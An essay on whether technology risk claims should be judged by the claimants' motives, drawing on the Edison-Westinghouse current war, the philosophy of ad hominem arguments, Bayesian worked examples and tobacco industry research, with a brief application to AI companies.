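# Judging technology risk claims by the claimants' motives: the historical record and AI

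## What it means to dismiss a risk claim by its motive

Motive-based dismissal means rejecting or discounting a claim because of what the speaker gains if people believe it, without examining the evidence for it. It is common in arguments about technology and risk, where few listeners can check the evidence themselves but almost anyone can see who stands to gain. Logicians treat it as a form of *ad hominem*, the argument against the person, and disagree about whether it is a mistake.

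In 1888 two systems of electric lighting were competing for American streets. Thomas Edison's company sold direct current at low voltage. Its rivals sold alternating current, which left the power station at 1,000 volts or more and passed through a converter before it entered the customer's house. Harold Brown, an engineer, had been killing animals with alternating current at Edison's laboratory in New Jersey to show the public how deadly it was. On 10 December George Westinghouse, the head of the main rival firm, responded by attacking the motives behind the warning. In *Letter from Westinghouse Electric Co, George Westinghouse, Jr. to New York Post*, he wrote that it was "generally understood" that Brown worked "in the interest and pay of the Edison Electric Light Company". He said that company was losing business to alternating current and thought itself justified in "resorting to any expedient"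 to stop it.

Westinghouse also argued the merits. He wrote that Brown had used large, wet contacts and placed them so that the current ran through the brain and spinal cord, which no accidental shock would do. Ordinary shocks came through the hand, he said, and healthy people had withstood more than 1,000 volts that way. He added that the wires inside a house carried fifty volts or less, and ended by inviting the newspaper to send a disinterested expert to look at both systems. Readers could check objections like the one about the wet contacts. A reader who stopped at "interest and pay" and gave Brown's experiments no more thought was dismissing them by their motive.

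The letter was itself a paid advertisement, and its author, Westinghouse, had plenty to lose. By his own count, his company took orders for 48,000 lights in October 1888, while Edison's company had sold 44,000 in a year. Each side of the quarrel therefore had an interested party, a person or body that gains money, power or standing if others believe its claim. Brown had issued a warning, a claim that a technology is dangerous, and Westinghouse answered with a reassurance, a claim that it is safe. A warning about a competitor's product can benefit an interested party as much as a reassurance about its own, though people tend to picture the interested party as a seller giving the reassurance. Both camps spent money to promote their claims. According to *The Parrot and the Igloo Notes*, the source notes to a history of climate denial, Edison's company published an 82-page pamphlet in February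 1888 listing people killed by alternating current, and Westinghouse hired a Pittsburgh newspaper reporter in October 1889 to answer such attacks.

### Three strengths of dismissal

A listener who suspects a motive must still decide how much it matters. The mildest response is discounting, which gives Brown's report some weight but less than the same report from an engineer with no stake. A stronger response is to suspend belief, giving Brown's report no weight and judging the question on the other evidence. The strongest is reversal, concluding that alternating current must be safe because Edison's man calls it deadly.

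These responses need very different amounts of support, and work on the genetic fallacy, the textbook name for judging a belief by where it came from, explains why. *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (Klement, 2002) argues that the origin of a belief is a good reason to think it true if a reliable process produced it, such as looking at a nearby object in daylight. If an unreliable process produced it, such as wishful thinking or a magic eight-ball, the listener loses a reason to believe it but gains no reason to think it false, since even an eight-ball is right half the time. To conclude from its origin that a belief is false, one would have to show that the process is what Klement calls "anti-reliable", meaning that it produces false beliefs much more often than true ones. He thinks such processes are rare, and gives examples such as teenagers determined to believe the opposite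 of whatever their parents believe.

Klement writes about beliefs, but the same reasoning applies to statements, including those of a paid speaker who may not believe what he says. Suppose Edison's side would have called alternating current deadly whether or not it was. Then the warning was equally probable either way (in statistical terms, a likelihood ratio of 1), so a listener should learn nothing from it and is justified in ignoring it. The listener could take the warning as evidence that the current was safe only if Edison's side was more likely to raise the alarm over a safe current than over a deadly one. It is hard to see why it would be. A company that wants to frighten customers away from a competitor does better with a real danger, which kills people, than with an invented one, which inspection could expose.

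Suspending belief is also easy to overdo. A reader can give Brown's word no weight without dismissing the claim that alternating current kills. If other people have reported deaths on the wires, those reports are as credible as they were before anybody asked who paid Brown.

### When an appeal to interest is reasonable

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* describes the circumstantial *ad hominem* as the charge that self-interest, rather than good evidence, supports someone's position. In its example, industrialists produce reassuring studies showing that pollution from their factories is within the law, and the public rejects the studies as self-serving, although they may be sound.

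The label causes some confusion because the philosopher Douglas Walton, one of the most prolific writers on these arguments, uses it differently. In *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme*, Walton (2010) describes a circumstantial attack as one that points to a clash between what people say and what they do, as when a child tells a parent who smokes that the parent has no business arguing against smoking. Krabbe and Walton (1993), in *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!*, call the charge of self-interest the "bias type". They find it odd that this charge faults people because their position fits their interests too well, whereas the smoker is faulted for inconsistency.

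Following Walton, we can ask anyone who makes such an attack whether they are concluding that the speaker's credibility is open to doubt or that the claim is false. The first, weaker conclusion is often fair, and Woods (2007) explains why in *Lightening up on the Ad Hominem*. People depend on the word of others for most of what they know, and a biased informant can mislead them without lying, by giving too much weight to favourable evidence and failing to notice the rest. The strength of a case for a claim depends on how well it answers the case against it, so a listener who learns of a bias has reason to suspect that something is missing and to look for it.

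How much the speaker matters also depends on whether he offers testimony or an argument. The Fallacy Files page *Genetic Fallacy* explains that a speaker's being a liar is a reason to doubt his testimony but has no bearing on whether his argument is valid. Edison's November 1889 magazine article, *The Dangers of Electric Lighting*, contains both kinds of support. He reports that he saw a large healthy dog die instantly from an alternating current of 168 volts. Readers have to take his word for that, and his stake in the matter is a reason to want a second witness. He also explains why lighting companies use high voltages, and readers can follow that explanation without trusting him. Forty street lamps on one circuit, at fifty volts each, need 2,000 volts, while dividing them among four circuits reduces this to 500 volts per circuit but requires more copper.

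Some logicians go further and deny that the charge of self-interest is a fallacy. Hitchcock (2006), in *Why There Is No Argumentum Ad Hominem Fallacy*, grants that it would be a mistake to use bias as proof that a position is wrong, but argues that people hardly ever do this. He gives the example of a Canadian government scientist who told an audience in 2005 that people with much to lose from a change in policy backed almost all criticism of climate predictions. When Hitchcock suggested that such a remark is usually a warning to scrutinize the critics' arguments carefully, the scientist agreed at once that this was what he had meant. Woods likewise thinks that the direct inference from bias to falsehood is too blatant to fool many people.

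Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, showed 439 American college students invented or unfamiliar scientific claims, such as that a chemical in a foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. Some claims came with an extra sentence, such as one pointing out a flaw in the research, like the lack of a control group, or one disclosing that the scientist had been a paid consultant to the powder's maker for over eight years. On a six-point scale, the flaw moved opinion against a claim by an average of 0.63 points and the financial tie by 0.59, a difference that was not statistically significant. Saying that the scientist had a reputation for sloppy work moved opinion by only 0.15 points.

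Some of that is sensible. The students had only the scientist's word to go on, and a fee from the manufacturer is a reason to trust that word less. One of the claims had a starting score of 3.03, and a shift of 0.59 would leave it close to the middle of the scale, which looks more like suspended belief than disbelief. It is harder to defend the two sentences having the same effect, because a missing control group weakens a study whoever ran it, whereas a consultancy fee is a reason to check whether there was a control group. Hitchcock and Woods may be right that few people reason from bias to falsehood, but a charge of bias can still influence people more than it should. Yap adds in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony* that unconscious bias can make a personal attack seem effective even to listeners who recognize that it is irrelevant.

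People can also give a motive too little weight. In *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues (2025) had participants read short news articles in which one expert made a claim and another called it debatable. In some versions the critic had a vested interest, such as a job at a company that made weight-loss pills. This affected how much 105 psychology students believed the original claim, but it had little effect on an online sample or a sample of the Australian public. The interest appeared only as an affiliation after the critic's name, whereas Barnes and colleagues described the payment in a separate sentence. The two designs differ in other ways too, but many readers may ignore a motive until somebody points it out.

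### Danger, size and remedy

A risk claim usually combines several assertions, and a motive does not necessarily undermine them all equally. In his article, Edison claims that a danger exists, says how large it is, and proposes what to do about it.

High-voltage wires were killing people, and the evidence of the danger did not depend on Edison's own authority. He cited a record of nearly one hundred deaths. In October 1889 the mayor of New York had proposed a resolution that mentioned numerous deaths from electric wires in the previous thirty days. Edison also quoted a French scientist, Arsène d'Arsonval, who had found in animal experiments that alternating current was more dangerous than continuous current at the same average voltage.

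Edison was much less careful about the size of the risk. He wrote that the passage of alternating current at these voltages "through any living body means instantaneous death", and he called this a simple fact that nobody could disprove. One survivor is enough to disprove a claim that absolute. Westinghouse, who had his own reasons for telling the story, had already described a wireman who lost consciousness with his hand on the wires for three minutes and was soon back at work.

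Edison's commercial interest shows most plainly in the remedy he proposed. The public and the mayor wanted the wires put underground. Edison insisted that this would make matters worse, because the insulation would fail and the current would reach houses through other wires. He wanted the law to limit continuous current to 600 or 700 volts and, ideally, to ban alternating current entirely. His own network under the streets of New York never exceeded 220 volts, so his proposal would have abolished his competitor's business without affecting his own. He also wrote that his company had bought the patents for an alternating-current system and that he had kept it from selling one, which suggests that he cared about more than sales. Still, readers had more reason to want a second opinion on his remedy than on any other part of the article. The world's power grids came to run mainly on alternating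 current, which is still dangerous but is managed with transformers and safety rules.

A critic in 1889 could have said correctly that Edison wanted to ruin a competitor, but that would not have made the wires any safer. An accusation of motive is about why someone makes a claim, while the claim itself is about wires, chemicals or the climate, so both can be true. They may even be connected, since a company has the money and the incentive to look for faults in a rival's product, and it will sometimes find real ones. Likewise, a claim is not true just because the speaker loses by making it. Klement imagines a politician who takes a position on gun control because a study shows that she cannot win election otherwise, and then imagines that the position costs her campaign donations instead. He thinks it is a fallacy to call the position wrong in the first case, and equally a fallacy to call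 it right in the second.

Some speakers cannot escape the accusation whatever they say. Krabbe and Walton describe Wilma, who sits on the board of a coal company and is discussing acid rain. If she says people exaggerate the problem, her critics point to the coal company. If she says the problem is serious, they ask why she works for a firm that causes it. Krabbe and Walton call this the Houtlosser Dilemma, after Peter Houtlosser, who raised it at a summer institute in 1991. They think Wilma's critics are entitled to bring up her seat on the board, and that doing so puts the burden of proof on her. But she must be able to meet that burden, for instance by citing an independent agency's investigation. Otherwise, the attack shuts her out of the conversation.

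The companies that build the most powerful AI systems are in much the same position in 2026. Critics accuse them of warning of catastrophe to advertise the product or to seek rules that would keep out smaller competitors, and point to the revenue when the companies call a system safe enough to release. Yet these companies hold much of the evidence about what their systems can do, so governments and the public cannot disregard everything they say.

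## How to score a past dismissal

People have accused companies, scientists and engineers of self-interest for well over a century. In many of those disputes, we now know far more about the danger than either side did, so we can check who was right. Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001) explains why even people with no training can do this. Few people today could say whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will know. Goldman thinks track records of this kind may be a layperson's best evidence for choosing between experts. They can also show how often people were right to dismiss an expert.

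### From the accusation to a verdict

The first step is to record who made the claim, exactly what they claimed, who accused them and when. For the quarrel over electric lighting, the entry would say that Harold Brown claimed alternating current is deadly and that George Westinghouse accused him on 10 December 1888. Edison's article of November 1889 needs its own entry because Edison went further and wanted the law to ban the current. Without the exact claim, a scorer can easily substitute a stronger one that is simple to refute or a weaker one that is simple to defend. The date matters because it limits the evidence that anyone could have used.

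The next step is to find out whether the alleged motive existed. In his letter charging that Brown was in Edison's pay, Westinghouse cited only what was "generally understood" as support. Brown's use of Edison's laboratory shows a connection, but a careful scorer would look for a contract or a payment before recording that Edison paid him.

The third step is to establish what people now know about the danger, using sources independent of both sides. Hansen and Tickner (2013), in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, followed a sensible order when they checked 88 alleged cases of needless regulation. They went first to international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then to national ones such as Britain's Royal Society, and searched journals only when neither had reviewed the question. They also looked for the reason when expert bodies disagreed. A scorer should also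 check who paid for the reviews, because for example some reviewers of passive smoking had ties to tobacco companies.

Then score the danger, its size and the proposed remedy separately, as right, partly right, wrong or unresolved. Acid rain shows why one overall mark is not enough. Some critics of regulation called it a false alarm that posed little or no threat to American forests, crops or lakes. In 1996 a federal research programme reported that sulphur and nitrogen had damaged some sensitive forests, especially high-altitude spruce and fir in the eastern United States. Hansen and Tickner therefore count acid rain as a real risk, and they are right about the danger. But the programme also reported that most forests showed no known harm, so a prediction that forests would die across the country would score badly on size. A remedy scores well if it reduced the harm at a reasonable cost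 compared with the alternatives. Edison's proposed ban on alternating current fails that test because safety rules made the technology usable without a ban.

The final question is whether the accusation persuaded anybody. The eventual success of alternating current does not show that readers believed Westinghouse about Brown, since high voltages also saved copper. Better evidence would be the reasons that regulators, judges or editors gave at the time, or a change of opinion soon after a payment was revealed.

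Experiments cannot replace that evidence, because their results differ on how much a motive affects people. Barnes and colleagues repeated their study of scientific claims with 199 American adults. Learning that the scientist had a financial interest moved opinion against a claim by 0.83 points on the six-point scale. Learning that he had fabricated data in the study behind the claim moved it by 0.67 points, and the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant. Van Antwerpen and colleagues found a much smaller effect among psychology students, who rated their trust in a scientist at 6.05 out of 10 when the scientist's critic had no stake in the matter and at 6.32 when the critic had one.

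### How much a warning should change a listener's mind

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds, where a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the listener's odds that the claim is true before hearing the statement, and the posterior odds are the odds after hearing it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of hearing the statement if the claim is true, divided by the probability of hearing it if the claim is false.

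Suppose a company launches a new industrial solvent, and a rival manufacturer warns that it is poisonous. Before the warning, a listener thought there was a 20% chance of that. The rival profits from a scare, so it would issue a warning 90% of the time if the solvent were poisonous and 60% of the time if it were harmless. The likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 60, or 1.5. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 4 by 1.5 gives 1.5 to 4, or a probability of about 27%. Suppose instead that the warning comes from a toxicologist with no stake, who would issue one 80% of the time if the solvent were poisonous and 10% of the time if it were harmless. The ratio is then 8, the odds become 8 to 4, and the probability rises to about 67%.

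| Speaker | Warns if there is a danger | Warns if there is none | Likelihood ratio | A prior of 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival manufacturer | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 27% |
| Toxicologist with no stake | 80% | 10% | 8 | 67% |
| Someone who always warns | 100% | 100% | 1 | 20% |
| Someone who warns more often when there is no danger | 60% | 90% | 0.67 | 14% |

The rival is more likely than the toxicologist to report a real danger, but its warning is weaker evidence because it would so often raise a false alarm. The stronger its motive, the more often it will raise false alarms, and the closer the ratio comes to 1.

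Reversing a claim requires a ratio below 1, as in the last row of the table. As with Edison and alternating current, a motive to warn does not produce such a ratio by itself. Something else would have to keep the rival quiet about a real danger. For example, if the rival's own solvent contained the same poison, the rival might keep quiet about it and spread a rumour about an invented defect instead. Reversing a claim therefore requires evidence of both the motive and a reason for that kind of silence.

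A listener who ignores the rival also learns nothing from its silence. The rival would stay quiet 10% of the time if the solvent were poisonous and 40% of the time if it were harmless, a ratio of one quarter. If the rival says nothing, the listener should lower the probability that the solvent is poisonous from 20% to about 6%.

Arbital's *High-speed intro to Bayes's rule* explains that only the ratio between the two percentages matters. A rival that warned 45% of the time when there was a danger and 30% when there was none would warn half as often, but each warning would be equally strong evidence. In real disputes, the hard part is estimating the false alarm rate. If the rival raised false alarms 30% of the time instead of 60%, its warning would raise the listener's estimate of the danger to 43%. We can't tell which figure is right just from knowing that the rival has a motive, but we might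 be able to from its record of earlier warnings.

### How listeners respond to an attack on the source

Oaksford and Hahn (2013), in *Why Are We Convinced by the Ad Hominem Argument?*, used Bayes' rule to model attacks on a speaker's credibility. In their model, the listener initially assumes the speaker is almost certainly reliable, and the attack lowers that probability. An unreliable speaker is as likely to assert a claim as to deny it, whether or not it is true, so their assertion has a likelihood ratio of 1.

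They give the example of someone who has no idea whether to invest in a company and so starts at 50%. An apparently conclusive argument from a reliable source raises the investor's confidence to 99.5%. If the investor then learns that there is only a 50% chance that the source is reliable, that confidence falls to 75%, still well above where it started. Attacking the source lowers confidence even less when the listener has other evidence. Someone who was already 80% sure that smoking is harmful, and then heard it from a doctor, would fall only from 99.9% to 92% on learning that the doctor smokes.

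The model also limits how far a doubtful source can raise a listener's confidence in a claim. If the listener starts at 50% and gives the source a 60% chance of being reliable, no argument from that source can take them past 80%. This limit applies only to testimony, not to arguments that listeners can check for themselves.

Oaksford and Hahn tested the model on 32 psychology students at Birkbeck College in London, who read 16 short dialogues. In some, one person has heard a man say that Ford cars drive better. A second person replies that the first should be certain they do not, because the man knows nothing about cars. In others, someone attacks a woman's recommendation of a contractor on the grounds that her father-in-law owns the firm. The researchers varied whether the first person leaned towards the claim or against it, and how strongly. The students rated how convinced that person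 should be after the attack, and later how convinced the person had been before it.

After the attack, average belief in the claim fell from 0.50 to 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the first person had strongly believed the claim, the average fell from 0.71 to 0.52. This is discounting, although the second person in every dialogue called for reversal. The model accounted for 96% of the variation in the averages. Belief after the attack always stayed above the starting point that the model implied, which was 0.38 in the strong-belief dialogues.

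These starting points are the weak part of the evidence because the researchers calculated them from the model instead of asking the students what someone would have believed before hearing the claim. The students were also judging a fictional character's beliefs about subjects like cars, not a controversy in which they had a side.

In *Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem*, Bhatia and Oaksford (2015) concluded from a later experiment that people are extremely sensitive to whether a personal attack is relevant as evidence. They doubted that jurors could ignore such an attack even if a judge told them to. Their conclusion is hard to reconcile with the results of Barnes and colleagues, whose participants were barely affected by a scientist's reputation for sloppy work, even though that reputation is clearly relevant.

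### Three tests of a motive

A scorer who knows that a motive existed still has to determine whether it explains the claim. Three tests can help, though each can mislead.

The removal test is to set aside every source that has the alleged motive and see whether the claim still has support. In the solvent example, this means ignoring the rival manufacturer and looking for toxicologists, doctors or factory inspectors who independently found the same thing. Goldman illustrates why independence matters with a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. If a follower is as likely to agree with the guru when he is wrong as when he is right, the follower's agreement adds no evidence, and neither does that of a thousand such followers. For the solvent, a second, equally reliable toxicologist who ran separate tests would raise the probability from 67% to 94%, while one who only repeated the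 first toxicologist's conclusion would leave it at 67%. Goldman does not require complete independence, however, because an expert who hears a colleague's reasons, looks for objections and answers them still adds some evidence.

This test fails when a whole field shares the motive. Goldman points out that researchers may habitually exaggerate the strength of their evidence to outsiders to attract funding, and that novices will find this hard to detect. Removing everyone with an interest in research funding would leave almost nobody, whether or not the claim was true. The test also fails when a company has the only data. If nothing remains after the removal, the scorer should mark the claim as unresolved rather than false.

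The timing test is to ask whether the speaker held the view before having anything to gain from it. If a chemist called a solvent poisonous five years before a competitor of its maker hired her, her salary cannot be the reason she believes it. But the competitor may have hired her because she already believed it, and its money may be the reason the public hears from her and not from the chemists who disagree. She may also have been sincere and wrong. The test can also wrongly count against someone who became alarmed only after joining a company, since that person may have seen its internal data.

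A statement against interest is a claim that harms the speaker's interests if people believe it. Suppose the solvent's manufacturer would admit to a danger 30% of the time if there were one, and only 1% of the time if there were none. An admission would have a likelihood ratio of 30 and would raise the listener's estimated probability of danger from 20% to 88%. Real figures suggest that such statements can be unusual. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. An unfavourable report from a company's own study therefore deserves attention. Bias may not explain the whole gap, because companies may choose to sponsor studies of the drugs they expect to do well.

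Statements that seem to go against the speaker's interest mislead when they actually serve it. Westinghouse told the story of the wireman who lost consciousness to show that people survive shocks from alternating current, though it reads like an admission that the current had injured someone. Likewise, a company may support a costly regulation because it would cost its competitors more.

### Hindsight, famous cases and prevented harm

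Knowing how a dispute ended makes it hard to judge the people who took part in it. *Belief bias and representation in assessing the Bayesian rationality of others* reports two experiments in which participants rated how reasonable a fictional person's judgment was. Participants knew whether the judgment had turned out to be correct, though the fictional person did not, and this knowledge biased their ratings. A scorer also knows the outcome, which the people of 1888 did not, and should therefore record separately whether the claim was true and whether the dismissal was reasonable on the evidence of the time. In the solvent example, a listener who puts the probability of poison at 27% after the rival's warning has done nothing wrong, yet roughly one in four solvents that prompt such a warning will turn out to be poisonous.

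The choice of cases is another source of error. Disputes over tobacco or leaded gasoline are famous because the stakes were high and the outcome was striking. If someone in 1950 correctly ignored a self-serving rumour about a solvent, the case is probably little known today. The proportion of famous dismissals that were right is therefore a poor guide to the proportion among all dismissals.

Collections of cases also reflect their editors' interests. The first volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in 2001, covered only hazards whose early warnings people had ignored, such as asbestos and radiation. Hansen and Tickner write in the second volume that the editors had asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but received none they considered suitable.

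Hansen and Tickner took their list of 88 alleged false alarms mostly from a few works, several of them by critics of regulation. They confirmed only four as false alarms: the American response to swine flu in 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and Southern corn leaf blight, a maize disease. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, and in another third the evidence was too weak to decide. Hansen and Tickner favour precaution and conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. However, they counted a case only if a government had regulated the supposed danger, which excluded scares such as the claimed link between coffee and pancreatic cancer. The four cases are therefore mistaken regulations, and the number of mistaken warnings must be higher.

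A random sample would avoid much of this. *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues, 2005) compared how cautious the two were. According to Fabry and Garbasso (2014), it drew 100 risks at random from a list of 2,878 and compared how early and how strictly each side had regulated them. The two were very similar over 35 years. To do the same for motive-based dismissals, someone would first have to compile a long list of them, including obscure ones.

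Even with a perfect sample, some cases would be hard to score because of the prevention problem. When people take precautions and no harm follows, the outcome alone cannot show whether the danger was real, and the better the precautions work, the less the outcome reveals. Suppose the government restricts the solvent, and the restriction would prevent all visible harm 95% of the time if the solvent were poisonous. If the solvent is harmless, there will be no harm with or without the restriction. The likelihood ratio of seeing no harm, for poisonous versus harmless, is then 0.95, so a listener who began with a 20% belief that the solvent was poisonous should end at about 19%.

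The prevention problem also makes accusations of motive more tempting. The European Environment Agency notes that the costs of prevention are usually tangible and immediate, while the costs of failing to act are less tangible and usually come later. After a precaution succeeds, people can see who was paid for it but can't identify whom it saved. For example, programmers spent years fixing the year 2000 computer bug, and little went wrong on the day.

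Scoring such a case requires evidence other than the outcome. Hansen and Tickner call something a false alarm only if later research gives at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the activity did not pose the suspected risk. An absence of reported injuries would not meet that standard. For the solvent, the evidence might come from animal tests or from the health of workers in a country that never restricted it. If neither exists, the danger should be marked as unresolved.

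## Tobacco and leaded gasoline: reassurance from the seller

People usually cite cigarettes and leaded gasoline when they refuse to take a company's word that its product is safe. These cases are easier to judge than most. Both products turned out to be very harmful, and millions of people used them for decades before governments restricted them, so the prevention problem hardly arises. It is less clear how much anyone could have learned from the sellers' motives at the time, or whether suspicion of those motives finally settled the arguments.

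### The Frank Statement

By the end of 1953, researchers with no stake in tobacco had strong evidence against cigarettes. Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill had linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950 by comparing patients in London hospitals, and an American team had just produced tumours in mice by painting their skin with tar from cigarette smoke. In mid-December the heads of most of the big American tobacco companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and turned to a public relations firm, Hill & Knowlton, for help. On 4 January 1954 the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", an advertisement that ran in more than 400 newspapers. They wrote that they believed their products were "not injurious to health", that authorities disagreed about what causes lung cancer, and that nobody had proved cigarettes caused it. They also promised to pay for research on smoking and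 health, and set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee to do it.

Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* draws on internal company documents that became public in the 1990s. They indicate that the companies created the Tobacco Industry Research Committee as a public relations measure, to convince people that the hazards of smoking remained unproven. In a 1978 memo, the general counsel of the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote that the committee's successor, the Council for Tobacco Research, had begun as "a public relations effort". The council had an advisory board of respected scientists but did not send it every project, and from 1966 industry lawyers made many of the funding decisions. Bero is not a neutral party either, since the American Cancer Society and a Californian tobacco research programme supported her work, but anyone can read the memos.

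The Frank Statement was wrong about the danger, and the companies had the motive that a sceptical reader would have suspected. If that reader had applied the removal test and set aside every source with that motive, the evidence from Doll and Hill's patients and the painted mice would have remained. The committee made the test harder to apply, because someone who ignored the companies but trusted scientists with grants from a research council would have removed only part of the industry's influence.

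### Who wrote the reassuring reviews

By the 1980s the argument had spread to passive smoking. In 1981 the Japanese researcher Takeshi Hirayama reported that the non-smoking wives of heavy smokers had up to twice the lung cancer risk of non-smokers' wives. Other studies followed, and scientists who reviewed them came to opposite conclusions. Barnes and Bero (1998) tried to explain the disagreement in *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*. They searched two medical databases and a collection of symposium proceedings for reviews published in English from 1980 to 1995, and found 106.

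Barnes and Bero classed an author as affiliated with the tobacco industry if they knew that the author had received its money or taken part in activities it sponsored. Two trained assessors with no declared conflicts of interest scored the quality of each review against a written protocol. They did not know who had written the reviews or what the researchers expected to find. The assessors and one of the researchers also classified each review's conclusion.

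Thirty-nine of the 106 reviews (37%) concluded that passive smoking is not harmful, and industry-affiliated authors wrote 29 of those 39. Barnes and Bero then used logistic regression to test affiliation together with quality, peer review, topic and year of publication, and only affiliation was associated with the conclusion. The odds of a review finding no harm were about 88 times as high if an author had industry ties (odds ratio 88.4, 95% confidence interval 16.4 to 476.5). The interval is very wide, but even its lower end is a large effect.

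These figures also show roughly how many reviews each group wrote. If two affiliated reviews found that passive smoking was harmful, the odds ratio before any adjustment would be 94. With one such review it would be 191, and with three, 62. Two is the best fit, so about 29 of 31 affiliated reviews (94%) found no harm, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13%). Affiliated reviews were therefore about seven times as likely to find no harm. A BMJ news report at the time, *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*, put the figure at 88 times, which confuses odds with probability.

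Barnes and Bero expected the reassuring reviews to be of poorer quality but found no evidence that they were. That result is weak because the confidence interval for quality ran from below 0.1 to 67.5, which is compatible with a large effect in either direction. Readers had little chance of identifying affiliated reviews themselves, because three-quarters of the articles did not disclose who had funded them.

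We now know that passive smoking is harmful, so the 94% and the 13% are the rates at which each group called a real danger safe. To judge how strong each group's reassurance was as evidence, we also need the rate at which it would have called smoke safe if smoke had been harmless. Nobody can observe that rate, but suppose it would have been 95% for both groups.

| Author of the review | Says "safe" if smoke is harmless | Says "safe" if smoke is harmful | Likelihood ratio for "safe" | A 50% belief that smoke is harmless becomes |
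|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliated with the industry | 95% (assumed) | 94% (29 of 31) | 1.02 | 50.4% |
| Not affiliated | 95% (assumed) | 13% (10 of 75) | 7.1 | 88% |

The ratio for industry-affiliated authors barely depends on the assumption. Even if they had been certain to call harmless smoke safe, it would have been only 1.07. Readers were therefore right to give their reassurances almost no weight. A reassuring review by an unaffiliated author deserved to be taken seriously, but all ten such reviews were wrong, and the other 65 unaffiliated reviews disagreed with them. Multiplying the ratios for all 75 together would be a mistake, because the reviewers mostly read the same studies.

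None of this proves that money changed anyone's mind, since the companies may have sought out scientists who already doubted the danger. Either way, a reassuring review deserves the same weight, because if the industry recruits only doubters, their reviews are as predictable as those of scientists it has bribed.

The companies also chose which results to publish. According to Bero, Philip Morris bought a German laboratory in 1970 and never published some of the laboratory's studies, which indicated that the smoke drifting off a burning cigarette is more toxic than the smoke a smoker inhales. A company that hides unwelcome results will sound equally reassuring whatever its scientists find.

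### The consultant whose figures showed a risk

The work of Peter Lee, a British statistician and tobacco industry consultant, shows why an industry source can still be worth reading. *Relationship of passive smoking to risk of lung cancer* (Lee, Chamberlain and Alderson, 1986) reported a study, funded by the industry's Tobacco Advisory Council, of English hospital patients. The researchers had details of the spouses of 47 lung cancer patients who had never smoked. People who had never smoked but were married to smokers had a relative risk of 1.11, or an 11% higher risk, with a confidence interval from 0.51 to 2.39. The study was too small to show whether the danger was substantial or absent. But the researchers also combined other published results, which gave a relative risk of about 1.3. They still concluded that any effect was "at most small, and may not exist at all".

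In *Passive smoking* (1986), Peto and Doll considered much the same evidence and put the increase in risk at 20% to 50%, a range that includes Lee's figure. They wrote that even a 20% increase would mean about one extra lung cancer for every 1,000 people exposed over a lifetime, more than 100 times the estimated risk from spending 20 years in a typical building containing asbestos. When Lee objected to their editorial, they answered in *Prof. Peto and Sir Richard Doll reply* (1986) that their differences with him were "of emphasis rather than fact".

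Lee supported his interpretation by arguing that smokers tend to marry smokers, so if some wives who smoke tell interviewers that they never have, their cancers will make passive smoking look more dangerous than it is. Peto and Doll agreed that this could happen, but added that other errors would hide a real risk, because everybody breathes some tobacco smoke, including people counted as unexposed. Readers could weigh both points without knowing who was paying Lee.

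Lee's pooled estimate held up well. In 1998 the International Agency for Research on Cancer published a European study that found a 16% increase in lung cancer risk for non-smokers married to smokers and 17% for those exposed at work. In 2015 Cao, Yang and colleagues drew on 16 meta-analyses, which are studies that combine the results of earlier ones, in *The Health Effects of Passive Smoking*. They found that passive smoking significantly raises the risk of eleven conditions, and they found no significant association with eight others. Lee's funding was a better reason to doubt his wording than his calculations, and anyone who rejected his 1986 paper because of it would have lost a good estimate of the risk. That estimate was more persuasive because it came from people with no reason to exaggerate the risk.

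Peto and Doll thought the contract for the 1986 study had protected its impartiality, but they objected to how the Tobacco Advisory Council used the study. On 20 June 1986, before the paper appeared, *The Times* ran an article on the study under a headline that said passive smoking posed no significant danger. The article described the study as involving over 12,000 people, although only 47 lung cancer patients were relevant to the question. Three days later the council sent the article to every member of Parliament.

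The industry was much more deeply involved in a later project, which Hong and Bero reconstructed from company documents in *How the tobacco industry responded to an influential study*. In the early 1990s, tobacco companies commissioned a Japanese study to discredit Hirayama's. The chief scientist of British American Tobacco directed it behind the scenes, and a law firm managed it. Two Japanese scientists were supposed to sign the results, but Lee published them as sole author. He reported that urine tests contradicted the claims of 22 of the 106 women who said they had never smoked. The paper acknowledged money from "several companies of the tobacco industry" but did not disclose that their scientist and their lawyers had run the project. Bero writes that Eiji Yano, one of the two Japanese scientists, later said that Lee had excluded data that did not support his argument, and that the full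 data led to a different conclusion.

### Electronic cigarettes

Despite this record, rejecting everything a tobacco company pays for can be a mistake, as research on electronic cigarettes shows. Tobacco companies sell e-cigarettes, so they benefit from research that finds they help people quit smoking. *Electronic cigarettes for smoking cessation* (Lindson, Butler and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 90 studies with 29,044 participants for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. In seven trials with 2,544 participants, about 10 in every 100 smokers who received nicotine e-cigarettes had quit after at least six months, compared with 6 in every 100 who received treatments such as nicotine patches or gum. The reviewers rated this as high-certainty evidence, and their conclusions did not change when they left out industry-funded studies.

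Excluding reviews by industry authors makes a large difference in Barnes and Bero's sample, where the share that found passive smoking harmless drops from 37% to 13%. The same kind of company was behind the suspect research on both questions, so a reader could not have predicted from its motive alone which claim would hold up.

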